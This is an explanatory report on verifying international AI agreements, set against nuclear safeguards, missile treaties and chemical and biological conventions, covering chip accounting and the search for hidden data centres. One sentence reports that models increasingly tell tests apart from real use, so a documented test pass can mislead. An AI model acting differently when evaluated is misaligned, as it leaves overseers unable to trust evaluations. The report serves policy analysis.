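# Verification and disclosure for AI development, compared with arms control

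## What verifying AI development would mean

Verifying AI development means gathering and judging evidence on whether a developer, or the state it works in, is following an agreed rule about how to build or use AI. The idea comes from arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, each needed a way to check whether the other was complying. No comparable international system exists for AI, though researchers have proposed several.

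*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for verifying such agreements. Advanced AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or escape human control. A state that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry and stays exposed to everyone else's systems, so it has little reason to commit unless it can see that others have done the same. But letting others see is risky, because model weights, training data and algorithms are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and evidence that would convince a rival may also help that rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's short science brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff".

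A state can do some of the checking by itself, with satellites and spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call these methods unilateral and consider them useful for the broad picture, such as how much a rival is investing in computers and power supply. These methods do not reliably reveal what a computer inside a building is calculating. Checking that requires the inspected party's help, so Harack and colleagues focus mostly on cooperative checks. They rated agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable. They thought rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable but could become so after five years of serious work. They expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

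### How a frontier model is made, and who makes it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developers start with data (text, images, computer code), programs that specify how the model learns, and a large number of specialised chips. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the chips run examples through the network, compare the output with the desired result and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this process, often for months. Training produces a file containing the final weights. Running the finished model is called inference, and anyone with the file and enough chips can do it. Inference, such as when a chatbot answers a question, does not change the weights.

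Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also found that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training (further training after a model's initial training) and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A check that looks only for one enormous training run may therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

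Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to a United Nations University article on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each stopped disclosing details such as training code, dataset sizes or training time for some of their most resource-intensive systems. Universities mostly train smaller models and publish methods that others can build on. Open-source communities modify open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and users can run them without being monitored.

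Because AI's makers are so varied, most verification proposals start from the chips. Data and algorithms copy easily, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several reasons why compute is easier to control. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, it sits in large facilities that outsiders can find, engineers can measure it, and its owners can deny others access. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, also manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which spares university laboratories and hobbyists from inspection. They admit that this limit leaves a gap, because a frontier model may not need to run at scale to do harm.

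### From a rule to a response

The parties to an AI agreement would first settle a rule. Each would then make a declaration, a formal statement of which large computing sites it has and what it does with them. The verifier would test whether the declarations are accurate and complete. Somebody would judge whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and the other parties would decide how to respond. In the nuclear field, different bodies handle the later steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, gathers the evidence and reports serious doubts to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do about them.

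Verification can build on what a party reports about itself, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of missiles. If Russia reported only its total number of intercontinental missiles, an inspector would have to know most of its bases to show that the figure was false. If it reported the number at each base, a visit to one base could be enough. A false report from an AI company would likewise be easier to catch if the company had to list its data centres and the chip-hours each job used.

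Evidence will often fall short of proof. In such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the doubtful point, then demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown of the computers in question. Partial penalties would be the last step. An agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

Verification can't start until the parties have a rule that a person can check, and "do not build dangerous AI" is not such a rule. The missile treaties made a ban checkable by turning it into a claim about what left a factory. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed containers big enough to hold a banned missile. The online essay *If you can't trust then verify* compares this case with the problem of checking computers.

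Baker and colleagues attempt the same translation for AI. To check compliance with a duty to stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, a verifier can look for evidence of further training or use. Further training would leave a new model with higher performance and a suspect history, and further use would leave new output from the risky model. However, a technical rule can fail to capture the purpose of the original duty. Even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, the model may still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the right technical rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

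Three claims give an idea of the range:

- **"This site ran only inference."** The claim concerns one known place. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so counting them does not settle the matter. The verifier needs evidence of what they did.
- **"No undeclared run exceeded the threshold."** This is a negative claim about a whole country, and one counterexample anywhere refutes it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations and a chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would need 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds to reach it, or about nine and a half months. A verifier must be confident of noticing that much activity.
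- **"This model passed the agreed tests before use."** Here the verifier has to know that the tests took place and gave the stated result, that the model now serving users is the one that sat them, and that the testing came first.

### Four subgoals and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and split the verifier's task into four subgoals:

1. Declared work was done as stated. The model or output really came from the training run or inference job that the party reported.
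2. Declared work meets the rule. An honest declaration can still describe a breach, for instance by listing prohibited biological data in a training set, and the verifier has to notice.
3. Known data centres are fully accounted for, so that nothing large ran on declared chips apart from the declared work.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no large collections of chips scattered over many small sites.

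If all four hold, no large-scale breach can have occurred, because every large use of compute appears in a declaration and every declared use complies. Narrower claims require less verification. To show that a site ran only inference, a verifier must confirm that the reported jobs are genuine and use up the site's capacity, leaving no room for a training run, but need not look for hidden sites elsewhere. The threshold claim requires the same accounting at every declared site, plus a search for undeclared ones. The claim about tests depends mainly on evaluating the declared model, though it fails if the party deploys a different model from the one it tested.

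A party that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to get caught. The regime's overall chance of detecting cheating is therefore roughly the chance at its weakest subgoal, or min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), where each p is the chance of detection at one subgoal. Suppose a verifier would catch a false report 95% of the time, a forbidden dataset 90%, unexplained use of known chips 90% and a hidden data centre 30%. A well-informed cheat would build the hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of detection. Catching 99% of false reports instead of 95% would not change that. Adding a second, independent method of finding hidden data centres, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise the chance of detection to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%.

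Baker and colleagues qualify this reasoning by noting that the breach that is easiest to hide may cost too much to attempt, and that small breaches can add up. For example, a party could keep 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse and secretly use another 5,000 in declared centres, and neither breach would trigger an alarm set at 10,000 chips. They suggest leaving a margin by setting the alarm for each subgoal at, say, half the size that matters overall.

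Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think the search for hidden capacity is the weakest part of verification in practice. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, monitoring known sites and tracking new chips can still work, but hidden sites get smaller and become impossible to tell from ordinary buildings. They report that the research group Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a well-funded inspectorate should do better. Yet the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on preventing violations at known sites than on hidden sites.

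### Two nuclear models

People who want an "IAEA for AI" and people who want an AI arms treaty often cite the same nuclear history. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear weapons policy, complain that AI writers switch freely between two practices that have little in common.

Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Their core task is to notice in good time if someone diverts enough material to matter for a weapon. In arms control, states that are usually rivals agree on limits, and there is no standard way to check compliance. Checks under the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, were extremely intrusive, while monitoring for nuclear tests can work entirely from a distance.

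For AI, the difference between safeguards and arms control affects who inspects whom. Having an agency confirm that a commercial data centre ran only inference would resemble safeguards, because a neutral inspector would be checking a civilian facility for diversion. A mutual promise by the United States and China to make no undeclared run above a threshold is closer to arms control, and the inspectors may work for the rival. The distinction matters because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. An AI agency with a similar exemption for the leading powers would inspect every country except the United States and China, the two that matter most. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same of AI.

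### How AI compares with what inspectors already check

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they cite most often are that software is intangible, AI changes fast, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Chemicals may be a closer match in some respects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that controlling precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, is a strong analogy for controlling chips. Chips and model weights differ so much that it is useful to compare them separately.

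| | Visibility | Civilian use | Ease of copying | Number of holders | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Emits radiation; enrichment leaves traces | Nuclear power | None | Dozens of states | Slow |
| Warheads | Easy to hide; missiles and bombers are easier to count | None | None | Nine states | Slow |
| Chemicals | Weapons work can resemble ordinary industry | Very wide | Recipes copy easily, materials do not | Many firms in most countries | Moderate |
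| AI chips | Large data centres stand out, small ones do not | Very wide | None; few factories can make them | A few firms hold most | Fast |
| Model weights | Invisible from outside | Very wide | Almost free | From one firm to anyone with a download | Very fast |

Baker notes that the supply chain for AI chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, which is an advantage for verification. He concludes that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware would shrink to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed. But chips give off nothing like the particles from centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium, which inspectors can detect from some distance away. Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. A thief who copies them gets the product of a vast training run without needing the chips that made it.

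A check is useful only if it is fast enough to leave time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier development between rival countries. In the model, as the stock of compute grows during the pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to respond.

A claim that a model passed its tests is also harder to assess than a claim about weapons. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can independently check against objective standards. AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without matching the skill of the people who built them, whereas judging what an AI system can do may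 require an evaluator as capable as the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This means that a genuine, fully documented pass can still be misleading.

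## How nuclear, chemical and biological agreements check compliance

Governments have been checking each other's promises about weapons for more than sixty years, with very uneven results. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material in most countries. American and Russian officers have counted the warheads on each other's missiles, and chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary factories. A treaty also bans biological weapons, but nobody inspects laboratories for them.

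### Counting nuclear material

Under its safeguards agreement, a country without nuclear weapons tells the IAEA which of its facilities hold nuclear material and how much each one has, leaving out mines, uranium mills and some waste sites. The operators keep the accounts and the inspectors audit them. For each area of a plant, the sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

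A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed fuel rods, the unaccounted-for amount should be zero. It is rarely zero in plants that handle powders and liquids, because material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the measurement uncertainty alone is 8 kg.

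The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The glossary also estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden theft.

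| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

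The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They are looser than they appear, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish making bomb parts from it before the next one. Baker also reports criticisms that modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than the goals allow for, and that a bomb may need only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity.

Inspectors seldom measure everything. The 2001 glossary defines a 90% chance of detection as "high" and a 20% chance as "low", and inspectors choose their samples to match. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each meant to contain 1 kg of plutonium, and a cheat has emptied eight. If inspectors measure 125 cans at random, each empty can has a 75% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all eight is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, which gives inspectors about a 90% chance of detection. For a 20% chance, they need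 to measure only 14 cans. The cheat could instead take the same 8 kg by removing 16 g from every can, so inspectors also weigh a few cans very precisely.

Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-evident seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the container, the last count is still valid. In 2025 the agency checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

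Once this chain breaks, inspectors struggle to restore it. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel's attacks began in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The agency estimated that, before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is about ten significant quantities. A year later, Iran had still not told the agency how much had survived or where it was (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would first check whether the old seals were intact.

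The agency calls any mismatch between the operator's records, the state's reports and what inspectors find a discrepancy. It treats a discrepancy as a possible anomaly if it involves a significant quantity or more of material. A broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in is also a possible anomaly. The agency asks the state to explain, may recount the stock, and can request a special inspection that goes beyond its normal access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot confirm that the material is in peaceful use, even without proof of a weapons programme, although Baker notes that in practice it reserves this step for cases with clear evidence.

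### Iraq and the sites nobody had declared

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. In Iraq, they made twice-yearly visits to certain buildings that took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered new inspections and gave the IAEA the right to look at any suspected nuclear site. Thorne, who led one of these inspections, describes what was found in the rest of the country in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq had denied having any material usable in weapons.

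The first team found most of the uranium that the agency had been counting, but could not show that a secret programme existed. The suspect buildings had been stripped and the traces covered with rubble. At another site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

Then intelligence agencies supplied photographs of Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team left. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. Guards kept the second team out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred lorries loaded with equipment. In July, facing a Security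 Council deadline, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

Counting declared nuclear material more carefully does not show whether a state has left something out of its declaration. In 1993 the IAEA began developing ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on places such as uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, which inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country to swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, though a state that cannot give access may offer another way to resolve their concerns.

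The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it changes what the IAEA can conclude. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

Even with the protocol, the agency relies on others to tell it where to look. Baker finds that it has no comprehensive method of its own for searching a country and that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspections followed. An agency searching for hidden data centres would probably depend just as much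 on outsiders.

Baker judges the track record of nuclear safeguards favourably. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb used secret facilities instead, and the weaker safeguards then in force missed several of them. Safeguards with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, but this is limited evidence because Iran is the only state known to have seriously tested them.

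### Counting missiles

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, the SALT I agreements of 1972, involved no inspectors because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would spy. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and radar, which the treaties call national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This was enough to count missile silos and submarines, which are large and stay visible for years, but satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

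The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and required the United States and the Soviet Union to list the ones they had and where they were. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

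The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The inspectors monitored a fence around the factory but never went inside. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through agreed gates. The treaty also required both sides to block any underground passage out of the site and let inspectors examine it.

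These visits ended in 2001, though a later treaty, START I, kept the Votkinsk monitors in place until 2009. Relying on its own intelligence, the United States then accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, and it left the INF Treaty in 2019. Detecting what it considered a breach had not brought Russia back into compliance.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It dropped the factory monitors, which, according to Baker, the American side had found expensive and not very useful. Instead, the two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, they had sent 17,516 notifications by early 2019, or about six a day.

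Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts let them count its warheads. One missile is a tiny sample, but a cheat could not know which one the inspectors would pick. If one missile in five carried an extra warhead, ten random picks would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one.

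Both sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data but said it would still keep to the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

This gave the United States an unplanned test of how much it could learn without Russia's cooperation. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It could not certify that Russia had complied. Satellites and spies could thus rule out a large breach but not a small one. The report adds that full inspections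 would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), this left American and Russian nuclear forces without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, and no talks were under way to replace those limits.

### Listening for nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion produces signals that are hard to suppress, so verifying a test ban requires less cooperation from the inspected party than verifying a limit on warheads. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a worldwide network of 337 facilities to detect these signals. Some stations measure shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles.

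Analysts compare when a signal reached several stations to work out where an explosion happened, as they would for an earthquake. They trace radioactive particles to their likely source by running a model of the winds backwards. The data goes to all member states, which judge for themselves whether somebody has tested a bomb. The network picked up all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

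The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspected site and drill for evidence if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. Inspectors have never been able to do this because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. The sensors already work because states were free to host them without waiting for the treaty. Baker puts the 2020 verification budget at about $100 million.

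### Chemical weapons and the limits of a list

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so banning them outright would have closed much of the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead defines a weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or ingredient counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to use chlorine but bans chlorine bombs, and it also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

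Inspectors can't observe a purpose, however. The convention therefore adds three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that states must declare each year:

- Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses. Plants must declare them above amounts that range from 1 kg to one tonne.
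- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Plants must declare them above 30 tonnes.

Large plants that make other organic chemicals have to declare themselves too. About 100 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check the declarations. They give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. They compare the declaration with the equipment and records, and look for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals. To limit the burden on industry, the convention says no country has to accept more than 20 visits a year to its Schedule 3 and other organic-chemical plants combined. If inspectors find something they can't explain, the organisation asks the government to clarify. Its members can eventually suspend a state's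 rights or take the case to the United Nations.

By 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared. But its schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to specific verification rules, can become outdated. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal, but no factory had a duty to declare it until the members amended Schedule 1 the following year. A compute threshold in an AI agreement, like a schedule, would give inspectors something definite to check but could also become outdated.

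The challenge inspection appears to be a very strong tool for investigating suspected undeclared sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. However, the state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them into the requested area, and it may shield unrelated secrets during the visit.

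No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one has to accuse another by name and may have to reveal how it knows. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state looks innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't use challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Syria fits this explanation. It joined the convention in 2013, with Russia as its ally, and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW investigated through fact-finding missions instead of a challenge inspection, and its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

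Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that, under an AI treaty, unusual patterns of computing should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. This removes one obstacle, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual and accept some false alarms. The IAEA tries to keep false alarms to 5% or less in its own statistical tests.

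### The biological treaty that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also defines what it bans by purpose. States may keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts that they can justify for peaceful or protective uses. The convention has no inspectors and requires no declarations. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories and outbreaks, but nobody checks what they send.

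Negotiators left verification out of the Biological Weapons Convention for several reasons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many officials doubted that such weapons had much military use. Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, so there is little point in counting them, and a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory.

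The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a large biological weapons programme. The world learned of it from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues note.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the draft included compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that the checks would be unlikely to catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence programme.

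Meeting one American objection would have worsened the other, because visits thorough enough to catch a cheat would have exposed more confidential information. Chemical negotiators had found a compromise that their industry could accept. The biological negotiators had to protect information such as a company's production strain, which a visitor might carry away in a very small sample. Model weights pose the same problem, since a visitor might carry them away too.

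### When verification has been strong

At a two-day research sprint in April 2026, two groups of researchers used the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to examine questions such as whether governments check the most dangerous weapons most carefully. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of checks, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave the most weight to the number of checks and depth of access.

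| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.35 |

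Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Biological weapons can kill on a huge scale but have one of the weakest regimes. Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, scored above the average for high-risk treaties.

The rankings are rough, and different weights would change them. The Antarctic Treaty allows its leading members to inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The scores also measure a treaty's written provisions, so New START scores 56.84 even though its inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed.

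Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar weapons and fears, and each was strong enough to demand the same access it had to give. Treaties with many members produced weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons. This explanation is plausible, but the two superpowers were also limiting missiles, which are large and easy to count, so the scores can't be used to separate the effect of symmetry from the effect of how easy the weapons were to count.

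Verification doesn't require symmetrical obligations. Under the Iran deal, one country accepted inspections and the others lifted sanctions in return. The 1991 searches of Iraq, which were more intrusive than the inspections in Iran, followed a military defeat. The Additional Protocol followed a scandal that exposed weaknesses in the existing system. Symmetry didn't make verification last, either, since Russia ended New START's inspections over the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to missile counts.

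The number of parties also affects who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from the same database. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47% of the time. These bodies relied on cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

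They also report that every clause in the dataset protecting satellites and other national technical means comes from a treaty between two states, and conclude that such a clause would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. That conclusion can't be right, because the test-ban treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe are both multilateral and both contain one. A multilateral AI agreement could copy their wording.

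Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to begin with reporting duties and checks that particular events set off, because deep access to models and training data is harder to negotiate. Baker is more hopeful about stronger checks. He compares three likely objections to inspecting AI chips with what states have already accepted for nuclear weapons:

- **Secrecy.** The owners of data centres may not want to reveal where they are. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers told each other the locations of their missile bases.
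- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting the chips in large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA spent approximately $150 million on verification in 2022.
- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

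The comparison holds only if engineers can develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, which Baker says still needs research. It also covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Within those limits, he recommends setting up a modest inspection system early, with legal powers that governments can widen quickly if a crisis like Iraq's makes them willing to accept more.

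## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors count advanced chips, much as IAEA inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium. Baker and colleagues considered alternatives such as electricity and algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up so little space that looking for them would be far more intrusive.

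Chips also have few makers. TSMC dominates both their manufacture and the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

The usual unit for comparing chips is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing power as one H100. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s. Including cooling, they would draw 32 MW, the same as 26,000 homes.

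Inspectors could count chips or data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise prioritising chips because every chip has to come through the same narrow supply chain. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at linking several sites into one training run.

### How chips differ from plutonium

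Owning AI chips is not a sign of bad intent, since the same chips run chatbots and scientific simulations. It is also unclear which chips count as AI chips. In its *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests ignoring most ordinary processors and gaming chips for now, but expects governments to revise the definition as algorithms improve.

Chips are also numerous and already dispersed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to small companies and unknown owners. Tracing a chip to its owner does not show which building it is in, and Epoch AI located far fewer chips than it traced.

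Finally, chips go out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb in any decade, but an Nvidia server with eight of the newer B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s. A treaty would therefore have to count computing power as well as chips, and lower its limits as better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need for the same results. There is little agreement on what the initial limits should be. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a ceiling on training compute, and the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

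### Keeping the accounts

An accounting system would track each chip from manufacture to disposal. It would start with the manufacturer's records, which list the number of chips made and a serial number for each. These records can name the wrong customer even when the quantity is correct. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, in breach of US export controls.

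Sales and customs records then show who bought the chips. US rules already require exporters to trace who ends up with them, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement is patchy among resellers and distributors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

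The range is wide because publicly alleged cases add up to fewer than 300,000, and the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling becomes public, with a range of 10% to 80%. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, gave a similar total.

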